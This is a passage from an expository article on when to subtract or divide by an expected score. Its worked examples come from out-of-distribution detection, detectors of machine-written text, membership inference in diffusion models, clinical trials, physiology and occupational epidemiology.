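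The correction also causes a loss in the directions that do separate the classes, like the drop from 64 to 56 in the simulation. It helps only if it removes enough noise to make up for both losses. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning leaves mostly features that help tell familiar from unfamiliar inputs. If so, the correction has little noise to remove.

Their figures fit this account. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the background distance alone had an AUROC of 0.529, so subtracting it discarded almost no information, and the correction added 6 points. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the background distance alone had an AUROC of 0.838, and the correction added only 1.2 points.

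### Rescaling features instead

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, give a different diagnosis. They tested 44 classifiers of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the Mahalanobis distance worked very well on some and badly on others of similar accuracy. The difference was associated with the length of the feature list (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In the models with poor detection, this length varied strongly both between and within classes, whereas it would vary little if features followed normal distributions with a shared covariance.

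Using one shared variance distorts the distance when classes have unequal spreads. Suppose class A has a standard deviation of 1 in some direction and class B has one of 3. The shared variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. An unfamiliar input 4 units from A's mean is four of A's standard deviations away, but its squared distance is only 16/5 = 3.2. An ordinary member of B, 4.5 units (1.5 standard deviations) from B's mean, has a squared distance of 20.25/5 = 4.05, so it looks less familiar than the unfamiliar input.

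In the models with poor detection, inputs with short feature lists got small distances whether or not they were familiar. Single-colour images produce weak activations and therefore short lists, so the detector accepted many of them as familiar. With one such model, SwinV2-B, the detector failed 10 of 17 tests on simple synthetic images.

Müller and Hein divide each feature vector by its length before calculating the class means, the covariance and the distances. With this change, SwinV2-B passed all 17 tests. The method rescales the features but doesn't correct the score by its expected value, so it isn't a ratio correction in the sense used so far.

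They also tested the relative distance, with and without rescaling. The table gives the false-positive rate averaged over the 44 models. This rate is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. Four of the five test sets may contain some familiar images by mistake, but the fifth, NINCO, has been cleaned of them.

| Detector | Five test sets (%) | NINCO alone (%) |
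|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Relative distance | 41.8 | 49.2 |
| Plain distance, rescaled features | 34.9 | 42.9 |
| Relative distance, rescaled features | 38.9 | 43.2 |

Without rescaling, the background correction lowered the average error by 0.7 points on the five sets and 4.6 points on NINCO, while rescaling lowered it by 7.6 and 10.9 points. Over the five sets, the correction helped 29 models and hurt 15. It lowered the error of SwinV2-B from 41.6 to 36.9 per cent but raised that of a ResNet-50, an older design, from 49.5 to 62.5 per cent.

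After rescaling, the correction did more harm than good. It lowered the average error over the five sets for only eight of the 44 models, by at most 1.7 points. Part of its earlier benefit therefore probably came from compensating for uneven feature lengths. Rescaling itself raised the error of three models, two of which already had well-behaved feature lengths.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, divide each feature vector by its length raised to a power β. A β of 0 leaves the features unchanged, and a β of 1 rescales them fully. They choose β from familiar data only, and this typically works better than any fixed value. Linderman and colleagues instead keep the background model and let the classes have different covariances. Their models improve on existing detectors mainly when the class covariances do differ or when each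 class has few examples.

### Dividing a fine-tuned language model by its parent

Developers often make a specialised language model by fine-tuning a general one on, say, legal documents, so they already have the two models needed for a likelihood ratio. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) divides the probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to a text by the probability that the general model assigns to it. The general model serves as the background model, representing human language as a whole. An earlier test of this ratio with GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, had found that another method worked better.

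The table gives AUROCs for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the familiar text in each row.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Single sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Whole film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| CLINC150 requests | Requests outside the categories | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Legitimate emails (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
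| Legitimate emails (SpamAssassin) | Spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Legitimate text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The 0.008 is mostly due to text length. Newsgroup posts are much longer than single sentences, so nearly every sentence received a higher likelihood than nearly every post. The parent model also gives long texts low likelihoods, so the effect of length cancels in the ratio.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the two losses on spam occur because the parent model also assigns spam a low likelihood. Spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, and the SpamAssassin emails contain blocks of technical header data, neither of which resembles ordinary language. Suppose an ordinary message has a log-likelihood of −50 under the fine-tuned model and −70 under the parent, and a misspelt one has −130 and −145. The fine-tuned model's log-likelihoods differ by 80, but the log ratios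 are 20 and 15, which differ by only 5. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the background model on examples of spam, the AUROC for text messages rose to 1.000.

The ratio worked less well on short questions. With a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics, its AUROC for separating maths problems from general questions was 0.214 and 0.130 on two of three sets of general questions, far worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the fine-tuned model answer each question and scored the answer alone, because a maths model tends to give strange answers to questions that aren't about maths. The AUROC rose to 0.638 and 0.614. Scoring the answer given the question raised it further for the maths model, to 0.739 and 0.751, but gave only 0.392 and 0.131 on the same two sets for a legal model. Only the ratio for the answer alone stayed above 0.5 throughout.

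A background from outside the training data can also help a detector that uses features. Lin and Gu (2023), in *FLatS*, fine-tuned a language model on requests to virtual assistants. They measured the distance from a new request to its tenth-nearest neighbour in the training data and subtracted half its distance to the tenth-nearest Wikipedia text. The AUROC rose on all four data sets, with the largest gain from 0.944 to 0.980 and the smallest from 0.997 to 0.998. The average false-positive rate fell from 17.4 to 14.9 per cent. Unlike the relative Mahalanobis distance, this correction still helped after fine-tuning, perhaps because its background came from different texts. The factor of one half resembles the partial subtraction that worked best in image search.

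### Learning the ratio with a classifier

We can estimate a likelihood ratio without modeling either distribution. Suppose we train a classifier to tell apart equal numbers of familiar inputs, drawn from p, and auxiliary inputs, drawn from q. For an input x, the ideal classifier gives the probability c = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) that x is familiar. Dividing c by 1 − c gives the likelihood ratio, p(x)/q(x).

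If half of a set of ten-flip sequences come from the earlier example's 75 per cent coin and half from its fair coin, the ideal classifier gives a sequence with eight heads a probability of 0.865 of coming from the biased coin. The odds are 0.865/0.135 = 6.41, the same as the likelihood ratio calculated earlier. Unequal numbers of examples multiply the odds by a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.

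Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this relation to show that several detectors trained with auxiliary data would, if trained perfectly, rank inputs in the same order. They also show that plain likelihood ranks inputs in the same order as an ideal classifier trained to tell familiar images from uniform random noise. Such training teaches a classifier little about how to tell one kind of photograph from another.

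The experiments used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and OpenImages, a large collection of varied photographs, as the auxiliary data. The table gives false-positive rates, measured as before, for seven kinds of images not used in training, for CIFAR-100 (one of the seven) and for new OpenImages photographs.

| Detector | Average of seven (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | OpenImages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of an ordinary classifier | 53.0 | 60.4 | 63.7 |
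| Learned ratio | 23.5 | 83.8 | 0.0 |
| Learned ratio, network also trained on class labels | 19.6 | 77.5 | 0.04 |
| The same, multiplied by class confidence | 16.0 | 58.8 | 0.6 |

The learned ratio detected images like the auxiliary ones almost perfectly, but it did much worse than ordinary confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the familiar ones. Multiplying the ratio by the classifier's confidence in its top class mostly fixed this and barely reduced performance elsewhere.

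Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply the same idea to small patches of street scenes to find objects that a driving system wasn't trained to recognize. They paste objects from another collection into the training images, take features from a pre-trained network and train a small classifier to tell the pasted objects from the rest.

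They worry about how such a classifier behaves far from its training data. Their example uses two normal distributions centred on −0.4 and 0.4, both with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary classifier becomes more confident as values move away from the centre, even where it has seen almost no examples. In this example the confidence is right, because the true ratio of the two densities at 6 is e^4.8, or about 120. But the training data can't establish that, and with real features the same extrapolation may be wrong.

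Their classifier instead estimates an amount of evidence for each side and adds one to both before dividing. Evidence of 9 for "unknown" and 0 for "known" gives a ratio of 10, evidence of 0.5 and 0 gives 1.5, and no evidence for either gives 1, the neutral value. The false-positive rate averaged 2.5 per cent over five driving benchmarks, compared with 4.4 per cent for an ordinary classifier with the same design. The largest relative gain on real road obstacles was on a benchmark with boxes and pallets, which look very different from the pasted objects; the false-positive rate there fell from 6.6 to 1.2 per cent.

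### Does better pre-training make the correction unnecessary?

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares two detectors on 59 combinations of a pre-trained network and a task. One is the Mahalanobis distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all the familiar features, which has the same form as the background distance M₀. The other trains a small diffusion model on the features and measures how typical each input's immediate surroundings are. Neither uses class labels or fine-tuning.

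The choice of detector mattered less as the networks grew. The table gives average AUROCs for 200 ImageNet classes against two difficult sets of unfamiliar images, with three sizes of the image network DINOv3.

| Network size | Single normal distribution | Diffusion model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.707 | 0.614 | 0.093 |
| Base | 0.797 | 0.834 | 0.037 |
| Large | 0.887 | 0.882 | 0.005 |

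On a test that separates film reviews from other text, the gap fell from 0.175 with the smallest version of the language model Qwen3 to 0.002 with the largest. On CLINC150, the largest version reached 0.903 with the single normal distribution, close to the 0.917 of the fine-tuned Llama 2 ratio, although the two studies may have split the data differently.

These results weaken the case for subtracting the background distance when the features come from a strong network. The relative distance works best when M₀ can't tell familiar from unfamiliar inputs, as in the 2021 test where M₀ scored 0.529. With features from the large DINOv3 model and CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, a distance of the same form as M₀ detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.970. Subtracting such an informative score could remove more signal than noise.

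Barkley and colleagues didn't test the relative distance, so this is an inference, but the ImageNet results also suggest it. Among the six most accurate of Müller and Hein's 44 models, the background correction changed the average false-positive rate by at most 2 points, lowering it in four and raising it in two. Detection isn't solved even with better features, as the large DINOv3 scored only 0.887 on the difficult sets.

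## When is it better to subtract, and when to divide?

The nuisance is whatever makes ordinary items score differently from one another. It is better to subtract the expected score when the nuisance adds to the raw score, and to divide by the expected score when the nuisance multiplies it. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so subtracting the log of the expected score from the log of the raw score also removes a nuisance that multiplies.

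Let S be an item's raw score and E its expected score. Subtracting is better when the nuisance adds to the score, so that S = E + d, where d is specific to the item. Then S − E recovers d, while S/E = 1 + d/E makes the same d look smaller on an item with a larger E. Dividing is better when the nuisance multiplies the score, so that S = E × r, where r is specific to the item. Then S/E recovers r, while S − E = E(r − 1) scales with E. Subtracting works here too after taking logs, because ln S − ln E = ln r, which doesn't depend on E.

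| | S | S − E | S/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 10, special part adds 5 | 15 | 5 | 1.50 |
| E = 40, special part adds 5 | 45 | 5 | 1.13 |
| E = 10, special part multiplies by 1.5 | 15 | 5 | 1.50 |
| E = 40, special part multiplies by 1.5 | 60 | 20 | 1.50 |

An analyst needs items with different expected scores to tell whether to subtract or divide. A single item with an expected score of 10 and an observed score of 15 fits both 10 + 5 and 10 × 1.5.

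Taking logs lets subtraction correct some errors in RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA copies that each gene has produced in a tissue sample. If a measurement error doubles every count in one sample, it adds ln(2) = 0.69 to every log count, and subtracting that constant removes it. But zero has no logarithm, so researchers first add a small constant to every count. Thron and Jafari (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Sample-by-Sample Scale Distortion in RNA Sequencing Data*, show that this leaves an error of about c/X, where c is the constant and X the measured count. With c = 0.25 the error is about 3 per cent for a count of 8, so they analysed only genes that average more than 8. Even then, samples in all the data sets they studied deviated from the average by amounts that varied smoothly with a gene's expression level, so subtracting one constant from each sample's logs couldn't remove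 the distortion.

### Checking the rule on ordinary items

An analyst can test the choice by regressing the raw score on the expected score among ordinary items. Suppose that the result is the straight line S = a + bE. Then for ordinary items

S − E = a + (b − 1)E and S/E = b + a/E.

Subtracting the expected score gives all ordinary items the same result only if the slope b is one, while dividing by it does so only if the intercept a is zero. If both scores are on a log scale, a slope of one supports dividing the original scores, because subtracting logarithms is equivalent to division.

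Often neither condition holds. The three items in this table are all ordinary and lie exactly on the line S = 5 + 0.5E.

| Expected score | Raw score | Difference | Ratio | Residual from 5 + 0.5E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 20 | 15 | −5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 40 | 25 | −15 | 0.63 | 0 |

Subtracting the expected score E from the raw score S and dividing S by E both rank the item with the smallest E first, although nothing is special about it. Suppose there is also an unusual item with E = 40 and S = 30, which is 5 above the line S = 5 + 0.5E that the ordinary items follow. Its difference is −10 and its ratio is 0.75, so the ordinary item with E = 10 still outranks it. The residual, S minus the value on the line, is 5 for the unusual item and zero for the others. Subtracting the intercept before dividing also works here, because (S − 5)/E is 0.5 for each ordinary item and 0.63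 for the unusual one.

Measurement error in E flattens the regression slope. Suppose the nuisance is additive, but the errors in E have a quarter of the variance of its true values. The fitted slope is then 1/1.25 = 0.8 instead of 1, and the analyst could wrongly reject subtraction. But 0.8 is still the right multiple of the noisy E to subtract, because the remainder is then uncorrelated with the noisy E.

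The method of fitting the line matters too. Exercise scientists often divide strength by muscle size to compare people of different builds. In *Analytical approaches to account for muscle size when evaluating strength*, Chatlaong, Bentley and colleagues (2026) tested this on 151 people, using the heaviest weight each person could curl and the thickness of the upper-arm muscle. Ordinary least squares, which minimises errors in strength only, gave an intercept of −4.9 kg. Standardised major axis regression, which allows for deviations in both variables and which some statisticians recommend for studying how two measurements scale, gave −8.7 kg. The plain ratio rose by 0.58 kg per cm for each extra centimetre of muscle thickness. Subtracting the least-squares intercept before dividing changed this slope to −0.07, with a confidence interval that includes zero, but subtracting the other intercept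 left a clear relationship between the ratio and muscle thickness.

Standardised major axis regression and ordinary least squares can imply opposite trends in a ratio. For 2,848 people in a US health survey, standardised major axis regression of leg strength on lean mass gave an intercept of −13.9 kg. A negative intercept should make the ratio of strength to lean mass rise with lean mass, but the ratio fell. If the relationship was roughly straight, an ordinary least-squares line must therefore have had a positive intercept. Least squares is the better choice for removing the effect of E from a score, because it estimates the average raw score at each value of E.

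A statistical test can't prove that the intercept is zero, and it may miss an intercept that matters when the sample is small. Chatlaong and colleagues cite Allison and colleagues' advice to use a lenient significance threshold for this test, such as 0.20 instead of 0.05. Plotting the ratio against E also helps, because the ratio can depend on E even when the test result isn't significant.

### When subtracting adds more noise than it removes

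Even if the nuisance adds to the score, the reference score may be too noisy to subtract. Let R be the reference score, let σ_S and σ_R be the standard deviations of the raw and reference scores among ordinary items, and let ρ be the correlation between the two. The variance of S − R is

σ_S² + σ_R² − 2ρσ_Sσ_R.

The variance of the difference is smaller than the raw score's variance, σ_S², only if 2ρσ_Sσ_R is larger than σ_R². Dividing both sides by 2σ_Sσ_R gives ρ > σ_R/(2σ_S). Subtraction therefore adds noise if the correlation is below half the ratio of the reference score's standard deviation to the raw score's.

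If the raw score has a standard deviation of 10 and the reference score has one of 8, subtraction reduces the standard deviation only when the correlation between the scores exceeds 0.4. Subtraction lowers it from 10 to 4.5 when the correlation is 0.9, but raises it to 10.8 when the correlation is 0.3.

An analyst can avoid the loss by subtracting only a multiple of the reference score, cR. The variance is then σ_S² + c²σ_R² − 2cρσ_Sσ_R, which is smallest when c = ρσ_S/σ_R. This is the slope of the least-squares line for predicting S from R, or the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of R. The minimum variance is σ_S²(1 − ρ²), which is never larger than the raw score's. With a correlation of 0.3, the best coefficient is 0.375 and lowers the standard deviation to 9.5, whereas subtracting all of R raises it to 10.8. Any coefficient between zero and twice the best one reduces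 the variance.

The best coefficient is small when the reference score is only loosely related to the raw score. This may be why image search worked best when it subtracted between a quarter and three quarters of a photograph's average similarity to nearby captions. The formula accounts only for noise. If the reference score also rises for unusual items, subtracting it removes signal too, as happened with the relative Mahalanobis distance.

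Medical researchers face the same choice when they measure patients before and after a treatment. They can compare the final scores alone, subtract each patient's baseline score, or include the baseline in a regression, which estimates the best coefficient. According to *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, the regression needs 1 − ρ² times as many patients as comparing final scores alone. If baseline and final scores have the same standard deviation, the variance formula above implies that subtraction needs 2(1 − ρ) times as many. The table shows the number of patients each method needs when comparing final scores alone would take 100 per group.

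| Correlation between baseline and final score | Patients needed, subtracting the baseline | Patients needed, regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 140 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 |

If the correlation between baseline and final scores is 0.3, a trial that subtracts the baseline needs 40 per cent more patients than one with no baseline measurement. *Bias, precision and statistical power of analysis of covariance* cautions against subtraction when the correlation is small to moderate, and favours regression in every case. *Simulation-based power calculations for planning a two-stage individual participant data meta-analysis* quotes the statisticians Vickers and Altman as saying that regression gains little over subtraction if the correlation is above about 0.8, as it often is for body weight.

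Subtracting the whole baseline also corrects too much. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, show that the change in a patient's score is always correlated with the baseline, usually negatively. If the baseline and post-intervention scores have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5, the change has a correlation of −0.5 with the baseline. Patients' scores then tend to fall if they started high, even if the treatment does nothing.

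### The long criticism of ratio standards

Physiologists commonly divide measurements by body size, and statisticians have criticised the practice for more than a century. Karl Pearson warned in 1897 that dividing two measurements by a third can create a spurious correlation. If three independent measurements each vary by the same small percentage around their averages, dividing two of them by the third gives ratios with a correlation of about 0.5, because a large value of the third lowers both. J. M. Tanner called standards per unit of weight or surface area a fallacy in 1949, and R. A. Kronmal renewed the criticism in 1993.

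Dividing organ size by body size causes the same problem as in the three-item example. If healthy organ size plotted against body size follows a line with a positive intercept, small people get high ratios and large people get low ones, so a large person with a normal heart can seem to have too small a heart.

Biologists usually divide a mouse's heart weight by its body weight, which is right only if the two are proportional. Oestereicher, da Silva-Buttkus and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 25,327 healthy laboratory mice in *Rethinking ratio-based normalization towards model-based approaches in heart weight analysis*. They fitted a power law, in which heart weight is proportional to body weight raised to an exponent. An exponent of one would support division, but they found 0.38 for females and 0.39 for males. With an exponent of 0.38, a mouse that is 20 per cent heavier than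 another has a heart only 7 per cent heavier, so its ratio is 11 per cent lower even though its heart is normal for its size.

Measurement error in body weight would lower the estimated exponent, but it can't plausibly have lowered it from one to 0.38, because errors would then have to make up 62 per cent of the variance in log body weight. Oestereicher and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the eight centres that supplied the data may have affected the estimate.

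Their simulations show how division can distort a comparison of two groups. They use a body measure, which averages 35 in one group and 30 in the other, and an organ measure. The table gives the average organ measure that each rule implies, and that average divided by the body measure.

| How the organ relates to the body | Organ, larger group | Organ, smaller group | Ratio, larger group | Ratio, smaller group |
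|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 + 1.5 × body | 82.5 | 75 | 2.36 | 2.50 |
| 1.5 × body | 52.5 | 45 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Unrelated, always about 80 | 80 | 80 | 2.29 | 2.67 |

In the top row, the smaller animals have smaller organs, but division makes their organs look larger. In the bottom row, division makes identical organs look different. The middle row is the only one where the ratio correctly shows that both groups have the organs expected for their size, because its line passes through the origin. Even there, the ratio only compares organs relative to body size, and the larger group's organs are still 7.5 units heavier.

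Division can also build a conclusion into a regression. Mooldijk, Labrecque and colleagues (2024) examined body mass index (BMI), weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, in *Ratios in regression analyses with causal questions*. They used blood pressure data from 5,922 people in the Rotterdam Study and adjusted for age and blood pressure medication. The table shows how many mm Hg an extra kilogram of weight adds to systolic blood pressure in three of their models.

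| Model | Person 1.57 m tall | Person 1.82 m tall |
|---|---|---|
| BMI only | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Weight and height as separate terms | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Weight, height and their product | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Because BMI divides weight by height squared, the model with BMI alone has to estimate a larger effect of extra weight for short people. It estimates that each BMI unit adds 0.54 mm Hg, and one kilogram adds 1/1.57² = 0.41 units for the short person but only 1/1.82² = 0.30 for the tall one. When Mooldijk and colleagues used a model that allowed either pattern, extra weight mattered more for the tall person. The evidence for this reversal is fairly weak, since the confidence intervals for the two heights overlap, but the data don't support the pattern that BMI imposes.

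Men have larger heads than women on average, so comparisons of their brain regions have to allow for head size. Brzezinski-Rittner, Moqadam and colleagues (2026), in *Intracranial volume*, tested four ways of doing this against a sample that needed no correction. They built that sample from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, by matching 5,647 men with 5,647 women of almost exactly the same age and head size. They then tried the four corrections on an unmatched sample of the same size: dividing by head size, dividing by head size raised to a fitted power, subtracting a fitted multiple of head size, and including head size in the regression. Including it in the regression came closest to the matched results overall, although every method left small errors in particular brain regions.

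All of these methods can mislead if the treatment under study changes size. Nakagawa, Kar and colleagues (2017), in *Divide and conquer?*, give the example of a mother's diet that affects both the body size of her offspring and how much they eat. If smaller offspring eat less because they are smaller, correcting for size removes part of the diet's effect. They recommend either leaving size out of the analysis or measuring each animal's size relative to the average of its own treatment group. Both options preserve the total effect of the diet.

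### Machine-written text: a ratio and a difference

Two detectors of machine-written text can be compared more closely, because they combine almost the same quantities in different ways. Both start from a word's surprise, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it. Machine-written text tends to have a lower average surprise than human writing, so a low average suggests that a machine wrote the text.

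The average surprise also depends on the topic. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking ChatGPT for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector without access to the prompt assigns this combination of words a low probability, and may classify the text as human-written.

The Binoculars detector divides a text's average surprise by an expected surprise. To calculate the expected surprise at each position, it takes the surprise that one model would assign to every possible next word and averages these values using the probabilities from a second, closely related model. Odd topics raise both numbers. The capybara text had an average surprise of 2.20 and a ratio of 0.73, which implies an expected surprise of about 3.0. Binoculars classifies texts with a ratio below 0.901 as machine-written, so it classified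 this one correctly. In tests on several kinds of document, it detected more than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000.

Fast-DetectGPT, also from 2024, uses a standardised difference, much like the (O − E)/√E used for hospitals. It subtracts the total surprise from the total expected surprise and divides by a standard deviation. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, found that leaving out the standard deviation hardly affected detection. Without it, the score is H − I multiplied by the length of the text, where I is the average surprise and H is its expected value.

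Since H − I = H × (1 − I/H), the ratio and the difference put a text on the same side of neutral, but they can rank texts differently, as they did with the hospitals. If two machine-like texts have the same ratio, the one with the higher expected surprise has the larger difference.

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, ran both detectors on texts that one small language model, Llama 3.2, generated with 37 settings for how it picks each word from its list of probabilities. The table gives AUROCs for five of these settings.

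| Setting | Binoculars (ratio) | Fast-DetectGPT (standardised difference) |
|---|---|---|
| Favour likely words (temperature 0.7) | 0.992 | 0.942 |
| Only the likeliest words that together make up 90% of the probability | 0.973 | 0.890 |
| Only the 1,000 likeliest words | 0.636 | 0.756 |
| Favour unlikely words (temperature 1.1) | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Slight penalty for repeating words | 0.071 | 0.444 |

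The ratio did better in most of the settings that produce ordinary text, but both detectors failed in the settings that favour unusual words. In those settings, Binoculars ranked nearly every machine-written text as more human than the human-written ones. Dubois and colleagues suggest a second threshold to catch texts with unusually high ratios. The test doesn't isolate the effect of dividing, because Binoculars calculated the expected surprise in full while Fast-DetectGPT approximated it, and Dubois and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference.

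Wang and colleagues tested the detectors on a harder, more realistic task, in which five newer models wrote texts from instructions that the detectors couldn't see. Across seven data sets, Binoculars had an average AUROC of 0.599 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.588. In the texts the researchers examined closely, the instructions lowered the expected surprise but hardly changed the actual surprise. The gap between them therefore shrank, and neither subtracting nor dividing could restore it.

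A new detector uses a different signal, how sharply a language model's uncertainty about the next word rises and falls through a text. Dividing this signal by the average uncertainty gave an average AUROC of 0.871, and subtracting the average uncertainty gave 0.858. The ratio did better on six of the seven data sets, but on answers to biomedical questions it scored 0.563 and the difference scored 0.670. In these tests, the choice between ratio and difference changed the average AUROC by about 0.01, while the choice of signal changed it by more than 0.2.

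### Subtracting log losses to find training images

The form of the correction mattered much more in a test of diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. A diffusion model's loss measures how badly it restores a noisy image, and the loss tends to be lower for images it was trained on. An artist could therefore use the loss to check whether a company trained a model on their work. But a plain image is easier to restore than a detailed one, whether or not the model has seen it.

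Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, assume that an image's difficulty multiplies its loss. Subtracting one log loss from another for the same image then cancels the difficulty. If the model under test was fine-tuned from an older one, the second loss can come from the older model. On one set of captioned photographs, the two models' log losses had a correlation of 0.989, so they shared nearly all the variation between images. When 1 per cent of images outside the training set were wrongly flagged, the corrected score identified 96.6 per cent of the training images and the uncorrected loss about 7 per cent.

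If no older model is available, the method compares the same model's losses at three levels of noise. Memorization of training images is clearest at medium noise levels, so Joseph and Hoshen take the log loss at a medium level and subtract the average of the log losses at a higher and a lower level. The following example uses three invented images, only one of which was in the training data.

| Image | Loss, medium noise | Losses at the two other levels | Raw loss minus average | Log loss minus average |
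|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, not in training data | 0.10 | 0.02 and 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Hard, not in training data | 0.30 | 0.06 and 0.90 | −0.18 | 0.26 |
| Easy, in training data | 0.08 | 0.02 and 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.03 |

A low score should indicate a training image. With raw losses, the hard image scores lowest even though the model never saw it, because its difficulty triples the difference. Using log losses gives the two unseen images the same score and the training image a lower one.

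The real results followed this pattern. Averaged over eight models, the log version found nearly 26 per cent of the training images at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The raw version did worse than the uncorrected loss, which found about 4 per cent. This is good evidence that difficulty multiplies the loss, but a different correction using raw losses might still work. In the invented example, subtracting 0.3125 times the sum of the other two losses, instead of half the sum, would give both unseen images a score of zero. The regression check would have suggested such a coefficient.

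The correction also helps less when difficulty varies little. In the main comparisons, the three-level method did worse than an existing method only on a model fine-tuned on pictures of Pokémon, which all look much alike. It found 56 per cent of the training images, while the existing method found 61 per cent.

### When the purpose decides

Suppose an exposure raises the risk of a disease from 20 to 30 per 100,000. The difference is 10 per 100,000 and the ratio is 1.5. An analyst needs the difference to count the people the exposure harmed, but to predict its effect in another population, the analyst needs whichever measure is the same in both populations. If the other population has a baseline risk of 100 per 100,000, a constant difference predicts a risk of 110 per 100,000 and a constant ratio predicts 150. Data from the first population can't show which measure to use, because both fit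 it equally well. The effect should add to the baseline risk if the exposure causes disease independently of other causes, and multiply it if the exposure amplifies them.

Estimating the cancer risk from radiation requires this choice. Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but governments elsewhere need estimates for populations with different cancer rates. In 2006 the US National Research Council published estimates for Americans in a report known as BEIR VII. The choice matters most for stomach cancer, which was far more common in Japan than in the United States. For every 100,000 American males exposed to 0.1 gray, a dose of about ten abdominal CT scans, the report estimated 25 extra cases over their lifetimes if the ratio of observed to expected rates is the same as in the survivors, and 280 if the difference between the rates is the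 same.

The BEIR VII committee combined the two estimates by averaging their logarithms, with a weight of 0.7 on the estimate from the ratio and 0.3 on the one from the difference. This gives 25^0.7 × 280^0.3, or about 52 cases. The committee then divided by 1.5, because low doses seem to do less harm per unit than high ones, and got 34. Averaging the two estimates directly with the same weights would have given 102 before that division, about twice as many. For lung cancer the committee put the 0.7 on the difference instead, because the effects of radiation and smoking seemed to add rather than multiply in survivors who smoked.

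## Which reference should the expected value come from?

Subtracting and dividing both require a suitable expected score. That score comes from a reference, which should share the nuisance with the items being scored but lack the signal the analyst wants to detect. If the reference is too unlike the items, some of the nuisance stays in the corrected score (under-correction). If the reference contains the signal, the correction removes the signal too (over-correction).

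Suppose 75 workers at a factory die in a period when 100 would have died at the general population's death rates for their ages. The factory uses a chemical that raises mortality by a quarter. People who can hold a job are healthier than average, so only 60 of the workers would have died without the chemical.

| Reference | Expected deaths | O/E |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 100 | 0.75 |
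| Similar workers who don't use the chemical | 60 | 1.25 |
| Workers at other factories that use the chemical | 75 | 1.00 |

Only a comparison with similar workers who weren't exposed to the chemical gives the right answer. Comparing with the general population makes a dangerous job look protective, and comparing with workers at the other factories hides the danger completely. Some out-of-distribution detectors train a background model on altered inputs to try to remove the signal from the reference while keeping the nuisance.

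### The healthy worker effect

Using the general population as the reference for workers causes an error that epidemiologists call the healthy worker effect. Severely ill people seldom get hired, and workers who fall ill tend to leave. Working populations typically have about 20 per cent fewer deaths than expected from general-population rates, according to *Mortality among Fire Department of the City of New York*.

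The effect can hide a real hazard. *Healthy worker effect phenomenon* cites a 1965 study of gas workers in which those heavily exposed to coal fumes had an SMR of 1.05 against national rates. That looks almost normal, but unexposed workers had an SMR of 0.84. Dividing 1.05 by 0.84 gives 1.25, so the heavily exposed workers had about a quarter more deaths, relative to the number expected, than the unexposed workers. This figure is approximate because the two groups may differ in age, which makes their SMRs hard to compare.

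Thygesen, Hvidtfeldt and colleagues (2011), in *Quantification of the healthy worker effect*, tested several references on Danish electricians. The trade has no generally acknowledged occupational diseases, so a good reference should give a mortality ratio close to one. The table shows the ratios for men who worked as electricians both at the start of the study and two years later.

| Reference | Adjusted for age and year | Also adjusted for sick leave, unemployment and disability benefits |
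|---|---|---|
| General population | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Construction industry | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Carpenters and bricklayers | 1.06 | 1.24 |

Changing the reference moved the ratio more than the extra adjustment did. The estimate from the closest trades is still imprecise, at 1.24 with a confidence interval from 1.04 to 1.48.

The study also shows how illness removes people from a workforce. Electricians who were on long-term sick leave a year later had 15.7 times the death rate of those still working as electricians. When Thygesen and colleagues left a three-year gap between employment and the deaths they counted, the ratio to the general population rose to 0.92, and its confidence interval included one.

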